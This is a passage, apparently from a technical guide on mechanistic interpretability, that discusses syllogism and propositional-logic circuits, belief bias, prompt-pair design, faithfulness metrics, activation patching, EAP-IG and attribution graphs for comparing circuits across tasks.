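The circuit probably develops during pre-training. A version of GPT-2 Medium that other researchers had fine-tuned on argumentative texts had nearly the same activation patterns as the original.

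### Belief bias

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. They may accept "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers" because roses are flowers, though the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

Kim and colleagues tested for belief bias by replacing the letters with words. The circuit was still necessary, but it recovered much of the model's performance only when the premises were true. Heads outside the circuit must therefore have contributed when the premises were false, as in "All people are blond".

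They also changed only the subject of the syllogism. In "All A are B. All B are C", replacing A with another letter shouldn't affect the choice between B and C, and on average it didn't. With real words, replacing the subject lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.66, a drop about three times the size of the original difference. The effect varied widely between prompts, but it fits their explanation that additional heads bring in knowledge about the words. For instance, "men" may promote "mortal" independently of the premises.

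Larger models show belief bias too, at least when they judge whether a finished syllogism is valid. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged these shares of syllogisms correctly:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
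| Valid | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 67.5% | 98.0% |

To look for the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a validity direction by subtracting the model's average activation when it answered "invalid" from its average when it answered "valid". They found a truth direction in the same way. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.48–0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Two control concepts that also involved choosing between two answers had similarities of 0.13 or less with validity. Adding or subtracting the truth direction in some late layers reversed many of the models' judgements about validity, so the overlap affects their answers.

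They suggest that models confuse the two because most valid arguments in training text also have true premises, but they didn't test this. Asking the models to reason in writing greatly reduced the bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias often remains when models reason in writing, though its prompt asked for only a few sentences.

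The bias varies in strength between models. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, found it in 12 of 14 models. It was below 2 percentage points in the best models and reached 46.9 in the worst.

Belief bias makes circuits harder to compare. If a syllogism uses real words, the heads that bring in world knowledge may also be part of the factual recall circuit. The two circuits would then overlap even if the model uses different components to join premises and to recall facts.

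### Logic or elimination

In all 15 valid forms, C is the only term that occurs just once in the prompt. B occurs in both premises, and A occurs in one premise and again in the conclusion. A model could therefore answer every form correctly by suppressing the repeated letters, A and B, without taking account of "all", "some" or "no".

Suppression of repeated words isn't specific to logic either. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a task in which a model must choose one name over another that the text repeats. In models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, it found a head that attends to the second occurrence of the repeated name and lowers its logit, much as head 11.10 does with B. These heads began suppressing the name later in training than other heads began copying it.

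The best evidence that the circuit does something closer to logic is that it works with arbitrary letters, works when the prompt is reworded, and transfers to three other syllogism forms. Kim and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is transferable and doesn't depend on content, but doesn't use general, abstract logical rules. Even "elimination" may overstate what GPT-2 Medium does, since a model that reliably ruled out repeated letters would score higher than 4% on Camestres. GPT-2 Medium seems to have a tendency to repeat the first premise and a mechanism that sometimes prevents the repetition.

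A decoy premise makes elimination much less useful. In "All A are B. All D are E. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the letters C, D and E each occur once, and only the link through B identifies C as the answer. The large models in *ImplicitHop* did well on chains of up to three invented facts even though the prompt also contained 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so they must have done more than rule out repeated names. But with chains of six facts, Kimi's accuracy fell to 29% and the other two models did no better than chance.

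Smaller models may do worse. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and answering the question required combining one of each. No model reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing.

### Circuits for propositional logic

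The most detailed evidence that pretrained models can follow a chain of premises comes from propositional logic, which deals with whole statements that are true or false. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) studied Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B on problems with two rules, three facts and a question. In one example, the rules are that C is true if either A or B is true, and that E is true if D is true. The facts are that A and D are true and B is false, and the model must work out whether C is true.

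After four or six worked examples, the models wrote a short proof beginning "A is true". To choose the proof's first letter, a model has to find the rule about C and then the fact that satisfies it. The rule about D and E is a decoy.

Hong and colleagues found four families of heads, which they illustrate mainly with Gemma-2-9B. Rule-locating heads find the rule the question is about, and mover heads carry this information to the final position. Fact-processing heads then attend to the relevant facts, and decision heads select the letter. MLP blocks had little effect, apart from the one in the first layer.

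The 13 heads in this circuit produced 94% of the normal logit difference when all other heads had activations from a prompt with a different question. Leaving out the fact-processing heads reduced this to 17%, and leaving out any other family made the model favour the wrong letter. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the MLP blocks ran normally.

In another test, Hong and colleagues swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer, and patched the signals that heads use to find their targets. The rule-locating heads were the most affected, as expected if they look for the relevant rule. Gemma-2-27B also has heads that respond to "and" and "or", and swapping one word for the other strongly affected them. This behavior is closer to logic than suppressing a repeated letter. But the worked examples show the model how to write the proof, so some of these heads may be following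 a demonstrated format.

Later studies cover more rules and longer arguments. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 types of rule in four models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families. Facts had their largest effect in early layers, logical expressions in middle layers and the question in late layers. The order was the same when the prompt gave the expressions before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text.

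Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of clean and corrupted prompts that a model answered correctly. When the facts came first, this left 38% of the pairs for Llama-3.1-8B. Guessing true or false at random would get both prompts right 25% of the time, so some of the Llama results may come from lucky guesses.

*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studied models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families as they wrote out several steps of deduction. Ablating about 3% of attention heads reduced the accuracy of individual steps almost to zero. It also harmed performance on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, much more than ablating the same number of random heads, so the heads aren't specific to deduction. The study examined only attention heads, so its results can't show whether MLP blocks matter less.

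There doesn't seem to be a comparable circuit for letter syllogisms in a large current model. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) patched newer models, including Qwen3.6, after a learned prefix had changed their judgements of syllogisms. Restoring the activations at the syllogism's tokens had almost no effect, while restoring them across the whole prompt undid 74–82% of the change. According to the paper, these results don't identify a reasoning circuit.

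### Choosing syllogism prompts

"All humans are mortal. Socrates is human. Therefore, Socrates is" is a poor test because a model can answer "mortal" without using the premises. It is probably the most famous syllogism in the training text, and the conclusion is true anyway. A researcher can check for this by removing the premises and seeing whether the model still prefers "mortal" to "human".

Other versions keep the structure of Barbara and change what the model knows about the terms:

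| Version | Prompt | Right term | Middle term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | All K are R. All R are D. Therefore, all K are | D | R |
| Invented words | All glorps are blargs. All blargs are zimons. Therefore, all glorps are | zimons | blargs |
| True premises | All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are | mortal | humans |
| False premise | All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are | blond | people |

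The letter version is the best starting point, but "A, B, C" is a bad choice because a model could predict C from alphabetical order. "A" and "I" are also bad choices because they are English words. Kim and colleagues used each set of three letters in all six orders so that a preference for one letter would cancel out.

Invented words look more like normal text. Poddar and colleagues used words such as "blargs", "zimons" and "glorps" to remove the influence of meaning. But most tokenizers will split these words, so each must start with a different token. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in their real-word prompts by keeping only single-token terms.

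In the false-premise version, the prompt contradicts what the model has learned, so it is useful for studying belief bias but not for isolating how the model joins premises. Its results may depend heavily on the model and the wording. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on factual questions whose prompts contradicted what the models had learned. Larger models tended to favour the memorised answer, but rephrasing the question alone could change how often a model gave that answer by up to 95 percentage points.

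Swapping the premises, as in "All R are D. All K are R. Therefore, all K are", tests whether the model is just copying the last letter of the premises. Adding a decoy chain, such as "All M are T. All T are V", tests whether it follows the right link. The researcher should then also compare the model's probabilities for D and V, the end of the decoy chain, because suppressing repeated letters could favor D over R but would not favor D over V.

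## Writing prompts that can be compared fairly

The four kinds of prompt make different demands on a model, but they also differ in ways that have nothing to do with recall, calculation or inference:

| Prompt | Answer | Length | Names, numbers or letters | Familiarity | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Texas is | City | 5 words | 1 | Common fact, common wording | Sentence |
| 36+59= | Number | 2 numbers, 2 symbols | 2 | Rare as a whole, common in its parts | Symbols |
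| The capital of the state containing Dallas is | City | 8 words | 1 | Common facts, rare wording | Sentence |
| All K are R. All R are D. Therefore, all K are | Letter | 12 words | 3 | Common pattern, new content | Argument |

A model's accuracy usually differs between the four kinds of prompt too, and any of these differences could make the circuits differ. For example, Chughtai and colleagues found components that promote answers of the right type, whatever the subject. So a circuit for capitals will probably include components that promote place names, and one for addition will probably include components that promote numbers, however the model finds the answer.

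Even the position of the relevant word can affect how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a list of eight objects in eight boxes and asked what one of the boxes contained. They extracted a circuit from questions about the first object and measured its faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's logit difference the circuit reproduces when the rest of the model is ablated (a score of 1 matches the full model). The circuit scored 0.93 on questions about the first object but 0.27 on those about the eighth, though only the position had changed.

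### Clean and corrupted pairs

The first step is to write a corrupted prompt for every clean one. The corrupted prompt should change the information that determines the answer and leave everything else alone:

| Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Texas is | The capital of California is | Austin, Sacramento |
| 36+59= | 36+47= | 95, 83 |
| The capital of the state containing Dallas is | The capital of the state containing Oakland is | Austin, Sacramento |
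| All K are R. All R are D. Therefore, all K are | All K are R. All R are M. Therefore, all K are | D, M |

The measurement largely excludes whatever stays the same in both prompts, such as the word "capital" in the first pair. Researchers should therefore use the same rule to corrupt every kind of prompt. Rai and colleagues replaced a single name in some of their tasks, but for addition they used an unrelated sum, such as 27+13 in place of 10+50. If a researcher compared circuits found in these two ways, the addition circuit might look larger only because more of the prompt had changed.

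Applying a single rule to every task still doesn't test the same thing in each. In the syllogism, changing D to M finds the heads that carry the last letter to the end of the prompt, but not those that join the premises. Finding those requires Kim and colleagues' corruption of the middle term. It is best to run both corruptions and report which one produced each circuit.

The two prompts in a pair also need the same number of tokens. One widely used extraction method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), estimates each connection's importance from activations along a path between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. This requires every position in one prompt to correspond to a position in the other. If a tokenizer kept "Dallas" whole but split "Oakland" in two, "is" would be the eighth token in one prompt and the ninth in the other, and the method would compare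 "is" with part of a city's name.

Matching the length of different kinds of prompt is harder. Researchers can pad the shorter ones, but padding may change the difficulty, so they need to check accuracy again afterward. When Rai and colleagues added the sentence "Mary was talking on the phone" to a task in which the model has to name Mary, GPT-2 Small's accuracy fell from about 99% to 68%, while two larger models still answered almost every prompt correctly.

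### Which prompts to keep

Researchers normally keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly, since a circuit found from wrong answers would not explain how the model does the task. But a correct answer can be a guess. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of syllogisms and guesses at random between two answer letters on the rest. On average, it will get 70% right, and three in seven of those correct answers will be guesses.

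Correct answers to recall prompts can also come from different processes. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) separates exact recall of a memorised fact from shallow heuristics, uncertain guesses and ordinary text completion, and reports that causal tracing gives different results for them. Averaging the results across a mix of these types could produce a figure that describes none of them.

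The filter also affects some kinds of prompt more than others. If a model gets 95% of single-hop prompts right and 40% of two-hop prompts, the filter will keep nearly all the single-hop prompts but only the easiest two-hop ones. The circuits for the two kinds may then look more alike than they would on typical prompts. Researchers should report how many prompts of each kind they dropped.

The prompts that remain should also have similar accuracy and confidence across kinds. Confidence affects the usual faithfulness score, which is a ratio:

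faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

Here "circuit" and "full model" stand for the score of each on the clean prompt, and "corrupted" is the full model's score on the corrupted prompt. When the full model favours the right answer only slightly more on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes erratic. *Query Circuits*, by Wu and Barez, gives an example from a multiple-choice question. The full model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, while the circuit scored 0.10. The ratio is 0.26/0.12, or more than 2, although the circuit behaved quite differently from the model.

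Wu and Barez propose a replacement, normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF):

NDF = 1 − min(|full model − circuit| / |full model − corrupted|, 1)

In the example, the circuit is 0.14 away from the full model and the corrupted score is only 0.12 away, so NDF is 0. This gives low-confidence prompts a sensible score, but it doesn't make them comparable with high-confidence ones. To make them comparable, a researcher can group the prompts of each kind by the probability of the right answer and take equal numbers from each group. But this matching tends to select the model's best two-hop questions and its worst single-hop ones, so the unmatched results are worth reporting too.

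Researchers can next check for guessing by testing every kind of prompt with part of it missing, as Biran and colleagues did with two-hop questions. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to circuits in GPT-2 Small. They wrote two reduced versions of every prompt, one to capture the other abilities the text requires and one containing only the last token. The last token alone can be enough for a prediction, as when "Francis" leads to "Bacon". They kept only the paths that appeared in the circuit for the full prompt but not in the circuit for either reduced version. Removing these paths changed the model's output on almost every prompt, while removing about 500 random paths had far less effect.

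### How wording changes the circuit

If every addition prompt has the same format, such as "36+59=", researchers can't tell a circuit for addition from one that works only in that format. The wording can also determine whether the model answers correctly. In Rai and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 85% of questions worded like "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" but only 17% of those worded like "How much is 20 plus 40?"

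Rai and colleagues also tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another version with different wording, complexity or type of name. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in one direction for 86, and in neither for seven. The researchers counted a transfer as a failure only when the loss of faithfulness was larger than sampling noise. None of the five addition pairs failed in both directions. In one, the circuit for sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the circuit for sums of two did not work for sums of three, as if the longer task used the shorter one's mechanism and something more.

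Putting all the wordings into one set can hide these differences. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition prompts and questions about boxes, then extracted a single circuit from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit contained parts of both, so its high faithfulness didn't mean that the tasks shared a mechanism. Researchers should extract a circuit for each wording before combining the wordings.

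The most detailed evidence about wording comes from indirect object identification, in which the model must name Mary, not John, as the person given a drink. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. Their method traces the signals from earlier components that make each attention head attend where it does, and it doesn't require a corrupted prompt. They drew a separate circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly, then grouped similar circuits.

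In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they split mainly by wording, with different circuits even for prompts about "working at" a place and "commuting to" it. Gemma 2 2B's circuits followed neither pattern cleanly. Franco and colleagues conclude that there is "no single circuit" for the task in any of the three models.

Some components appeared in both of GPT-2's groups but worked differently in each. Head 9 in layer 9 helps move the right name to the output in both groups, but the signals it received in one had directions nearly unrelated or opposite to those in the other. When the right name came second in the opening clause, four earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair. When it came first, the model relied on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are suggestive rather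 than conclusive.

Whether wording changes the circuit therefore depends partly on how finely researchers describe the circuit. The groups were less distinct when Franco and colleagues compared only components and connections, without the signals. Li and Subramani found a similar contrast between coarse and fine units in six tasks. For each task, they identified the units that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the prompts, then measured what share of each prompt's circuit those units made up. The median share was 88.6% for whole components and 3.9% for individual neurons. Comparing whole components gives more stable results but can miss a change in what the components do.

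Some of the variation between single prompts also comes from the extraction method. Wu and Barez compared circuits for individual prompts with one averaged over the whole task, using 1,000 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections. The individual circuits recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while the task circuit recovered about 65%. They attribute the gap to noisy gradients and to scoring connections one at a time, which ignores how they interact.

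A circuit extracted from a paraphrase sometimes worked better on the original prompt than the circuit extracted from that prompt. Wu and Barez therefore extracted circuits from the prompt and nine paraphrases, and kept the one that was most faithful on the original. On general knowledge questions from MMLU, circuits with 1.3% of a Llama model's connections reached an average NDF of 0.6. The ordinary method needed 51.7% of the connections to do as well.

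Taking the best of ten circuits will raise the score even if the circuits differ only by chance. But for one randomly chosen prompt, 66 connections appeared in the task circuit and in every circuit from the prompt and its paraphrases, each of which had 500 connections. Another 23 appeared in all of these circuits except the one for the original wording. A difference between one Texas graph and one Dallas graph could easily come from wording alone, so it needs to be confirmed on paraphrases of both prompts.

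### How many prompts are needed

There is no agreed minimum number of prompts. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 others to test it, while Li and Subramani used 1,000 and 200. The test prompts must be separate, or the circuit's score will partly reflect quirks of the prompts used to find it. A random split isn't enough for location prompts, because it could put Dallas in one set and Houston in the other, and both prompts require recalling the capital of Texas. It is better to hold out whole states, along with at least one wording of the prompt.

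Even large sets of prompts can give unstable circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly sampled from the same prompts with replacement and extracted a circuit from each sample. The average Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, was only 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections.

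Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling did. This doesn't necessarily contradict Franco and colleagues' results, because an average over many prompts can stay similar even when the circuits for individual prompts differ.

More prompts alone may not solve the problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and found that the extraction method CEAP produced more consistent circuits than EAP-IG at similar faithfulness. It also kept each prompt template separate, because different templates activated distinct circuits. One test is to split the prompts of one kind in half at random and extract a circuit from each half. If these two circuits differ as much as circuits from two kinds of prompt do, the set is too small or the method too noisy to support a comparison.

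Some kinds of prompt are also scarcer than others. Two-digit sums and letter syllogisms each offer thousands of prompts, but the US has only 50 state capitals. Pairing each state with the 49 others as corrupted prompts gives 2,450 pairs, but these still test only 50 facts. Adding countries and their capitals would increase the number of facts. Each kind should contribute the same number of prompts, because a larger set would give a steadier average, which could make that kind's circuit look more consistent than the others.

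### A crossed design

The following design is an illustration, not a published prompt set. Every answer is "Austin", while the number of steps and the source of the facts vary separately:

| | Facts from memory | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One step | The capital of Texas is | Austin is the capital of Texas. The capital of Texas is |
| Two steps | The capital of the state containing Dallas is | Dallas is in Texas. Austin is the capital of Texas. The capital of the state containing Dallas is |

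The two prompts on the left differ in the number of steps, and the model has to recall every fact in both. The two on the bottom row have the same question but differ in where the facts come from. The prompt at the top right makes it possible to test whether an extra step has the same effect when the prompt supplies the facts. It gives the fact in a different word order from the question, so an induction head can't answer by continuing an earlier "The capital of Texas is".

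"Austin" is the only capital named in the right-hand prompts, so the model could copy it. Adding "Oakland is in California. Sacramento is the capital of California." makes the model choose between two capitals. It also allows a corrupted prompt that asks about Oakland or California instead. All four versions can then use the same logit difference, "Austin" minus "Sacramento".

With these extra facts, the two-step prompt on the right has 28 words and the one on the left has eight. A researcher can lengthen the left-hand prompts with unrelated facts in the same form, such as "Detroit is in Michigan. Lansing is the capital of Michigan.", without supplying the facts needed to answer them. The accuracy gap is harder to remove. The models in *ImplicitHop* did much better when the prompt supplied the facts, so comparing the two sources of facts also compares easy questions with hard ones unless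 the researcher matches accuracy. On the left, the model could still answer from a direct association between Dallas and Austin instead of taking the two steps.

Supplying the facts doesn't guarantee that the model uses them, because it already knows where Dallas is. Invented places solve this:

"Tollen is in Varsk. Austin is the capital of Varsk. Pellin is in Dorvane. Sacramento is the capital of Dorvane. The capital of the state containing Tollen is"

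The answer is still "Austin", and asking about Pellin changes it to "Sacramento". Unless it guesses correctly, the model has to link Tollen to Varsk and Varsk to Austin, much as it links the terms of a syllogism. But the invented names will probably take more tokens than the real ones, and the prompt conflicts with what the model learned about Austin in training. Inventing the capitals too would remove the conflict, but the versions would then have different answers.

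Addition doesn't fit this design because its answer is a number. A researcher can instead match an addition prompt with a recall prompt that also has a numerical answer, such as "What is the sum of 23 and 27? Answer:" and "What is the atomic number of tin? Answer:". Both answers are 50, and the wording is similar. A researcher can also vary the number of steps while keeping the answer the same, as in Rai and colleagues' prompts "10 + 50 =" and "10 + 30 + 20 =", which both have the answer 60.

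Addition prompts can't vary the source of the information in the same way. The prompt already contains both numbers, while the model's weights hold whatever it uses to add them. Writing "23+27=50" before the question would turn the task into copying, whereas a model given the facts about Dallas and Texas still has to combine them. Invented numbers don't help, because an unknown numeral has no value to add. A prompt could define one, as in "Let blick be 23", but the model would then have to look up its value and still use its weights to add.

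## Choosing how to extract the circuits

After preparing the prompts, a researcher has to choose the units of the circuit and a method for finding them. These choices can matter as much as the prompts. Li and Subramani found that the circuits two methods extracted for the same task were less similar than the circuits one of those methods extracted for two different tasks.

### Components, neurons or features

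The models that Li and Subramani studied have at most 1,188 components, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. There can be even more features. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, though only about 235 are active on an average token.

Components are the easiest to compare across prompts because there are few enough to test one by one. But MLP blocks can take up nearly all of a circuit. When Li and Subramani used the extraction method EAP-IG on two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit with 10% of its components has 23 members. If 22 of those are MLP blocks, any two such circuits must share at least 18 components, whatever the tasks.

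Neurons give a more detailed picture of the circuit, and researchers can ablate them without training anything first. Features are easier to name, but they are part of the transcoder rather than the model, so a graph may lack a feature for Texas only because the transcoder didn't learn one.

The best unit of analysis also depends on the prompt. A short list of attention heads describes much of GPT-2 Medium's syllogism circuit, but a list of whole MLP blocks explains little about addition. We will therefore learn more about syllogisms than about addition if we compare circuits only by their attention heads and MLP blocks.

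### Activation patching

Activation patching is the most direct way to measure what a component does. A normalised score expresses how far one component's clean output, copied into the corrupted run, moves the logit difference toward its clean value:

patching score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit for "Austin" minus the logit for "Sacramento" is 4 on "The capital of Texas is" and −3 on "The capital of California is". The researcher runs the California prompt but replaces one attention head's output with its output from the Texas prompt, and the difference rises to 0.5. The head's score is (0.5 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.5, so replacing its output alone closes half of the gap between the two prompts.

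Patching in the other direction can give a different answer. If the researcher runs the Texas prompt and copies in the same head's output from the California prompt, the difference might fall only from 4 to 3, a seventh of the gap. This can happen when several heads carry the name of the state. Restoring one of them helps a lot, but replacing one has little effect because the others still carry the name. Researchers should therefore patch in the same direction for every kind of prompt.

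Patching can't detect computation that happens before the first token that differs between the prompts. Attention heads can't attend to later tokens, so the activations on "The capital of" are identical in the Texas and California runs. Every component scores zero at those positions, even if it is needed to identify the question as one about a capital. Swapping only the subject therefore makes recall appear to start at the subject. A second corrupted prompt that changes the relation, such as "The governor of Texas is", would let patching measure components from "capital" onward.

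The same problem affects addition. If the corrupted prompt for "36+59=" is "36+47=", everything at "36" scores zero, even though the model needs that number to compute the sum.

### Estimating the effects of patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component and every pair of prompts. With 1,000 pairs, that is 234,000 runs for the components of Gemma 2 2B, and more than 200 million for the neurons of any model in Li and Subramani's study. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects using gradients. The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes. Multiplying it by the difference between the corrupted and clean activations estimates what patching would do:

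estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to the connections between a model's components, and scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

EAP's estimate fails when the gradient at the clean prompt doesn't reflect how the logit difference changes between the clean and corrupted activations. Suppose the logit difference rises by 1 for each unit of some activation until the activation reaches 2, and then stays flat. If the activation is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching in the corrupted value lowers the logit difference by 2. But the gradient at 4 is zero, so EAP's estimate of the effect is zero.

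Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced EAP-IG to fix this. It averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. For a connection from component u to component v,

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ gᵥ(k), for k = 1 to m

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts. The term gᵥ(k) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of v when the model runs on a blend of the two prompts' token embeddings, k/m of the way from corrupted to clean. Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough.

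In the example above, if the activation changes linearly with the blend, its values at the five points are 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so its average is 0.4. The estimated effect is (0 − 4) × 0.4 = −1.6, which is much closer to the true effect of −2.

How well the EAP and EAP-IG estimates work depends on the task. Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 Small, including on prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of" (Albania). On these prompts, EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher in faithfulness than EAP's at every circuit size. On indirect object identification, with logit difference as the metric, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from real activation patching quickly passed 0.8. A recall circuit could therefore look more complete than a syllogism circuit just because the estimate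 suits recall better. Checking this by running real activation patching on the highest-scoring components for every kind of prompt takes little compute.

Hanna and colleagues select connections by the absolute size of their scores, so they keep those that work against the right answer. Selecting only helpful connections would give a circuit that performs better but describes the model less accurately. In GPT-2 Medium's syllogism circuit, that method would leave out the induction heads that make the model more likely to repeat the first premise.

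EAP-IG also works with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's whole set of output probabilities has shifted. With this metric, the researcher doesn't have to choose a wrong answer, which avoids the distortions a badly chosen one can cause. Plain EAP can't use it because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean prompt.

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing the model's output among the parts that produced it. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared RelP and attribution patching with real patching of GPT-2 Large's MLP blocks on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts. The correlation with real patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. But RelP's rule for attention treats the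 attention weights as constants, so it may undervalue a component that mainly changes which tokens a later head attends to.

### Building an attribution graph

Patching can show that an MLP block is important, but not what it computes. Attribution graphs are designed to show intermediate results such as "Texas" or "ends in 5", and they don't require a corrupted prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph in five steps.

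1. **Train a transcoder.** Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the basic method. A transcoder reads the input x of an MLP block, activates a few features and adds up their output vectors to imitate the block. Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − transcoder(x)‖² plus a penalty on the total activation of the features. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP block and all later ones.
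2. **Replace the MLP blocks and add the errors back.** With the transcoder in place of its MLP blocks, a small 18-layer model gave the same top answer as before on only about half of a set of test prompts. The method therefore adds error nodes, which hold the difference between each block's real output and the transcoder's imitation. With these included, the substitute reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly.
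3. **Freeze the attention patterns.** The method records how strongly each head attended to each token and treats those values as constants. It does the same with the scaling factors that keep the residual stream at a stable size. The effect of one feature on the input to another is then linear.
4. **Calculate the edges.** Each edge is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to the later one.
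5. **Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the method keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the answer.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. The edge between them has a value of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If a "capital" feature adds 0.8 and error nodes add 0.7, the total input to "say Austin" is 3.0. Nearly a quarter of it comes from the error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so the researcher can't trace that part further.

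To prune the graph, the method makes the edge weights positive and scales those entering each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights. If "Dallas" supplies half the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to "say Austin", the path's strength is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The influence of one node on another is the sum of the strengths of the paths between them. If A is the matrix of scaled edge weights, the matrix of influences is A + A² + A³ and so on. The default settings typically remove about 90% of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%.

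### How far to trust the graph

The graph describes the substitute, which may reach the same output differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore check whether changing features in the real model has the effects that the graph predicts. When they ablated one feature, the size of the change in another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores. The predictions were reasonably accurate a few layers after the change and much worse further on. In their case studies, they usually tried the change at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect, which makes the tests easier to pass.

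Even a correct graph can misrepresent how many steps the model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each covered one layer produced a path through seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this to features in layer 1. Counting the steps in two graphs is therefore not a safe way to conclude that the Dallas prompt takes more steps than the Texas prompt.

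The graphs also show only active features, so if the model avoids a wrong answer by switching off the features that promote it, those features are missing. This is another reason for caution with syllogisms, because suppressing the middle term is an important part of the syllogism circuit in GPT-2 Medium.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, tested the method on a circuit already studied by other researchers. GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder and found features that clearly relate to larger numbers, but one of the most influential promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. Selecting the features with a single prompt about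 1711 may explain some of this. The transcoder may also divide up the computation differently from the model's own neurons.

Researchers can draw these graphs with *circuit-tracer*, a library by Hanna and colleagues that handles models with up to 14 billion parameters. The website Neuronpedia offers the library through an interface that needs no code. Training the transcoders takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, so most users will want a model that already has one.

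By default, *circuit-tracer* explains up to ten of the most likely next tokens. It can also explain the difference between two logits, which is better for comparing a graph with patching results because both then measure what favours "Austin" over "Sacramento".

### Explaining where heads look

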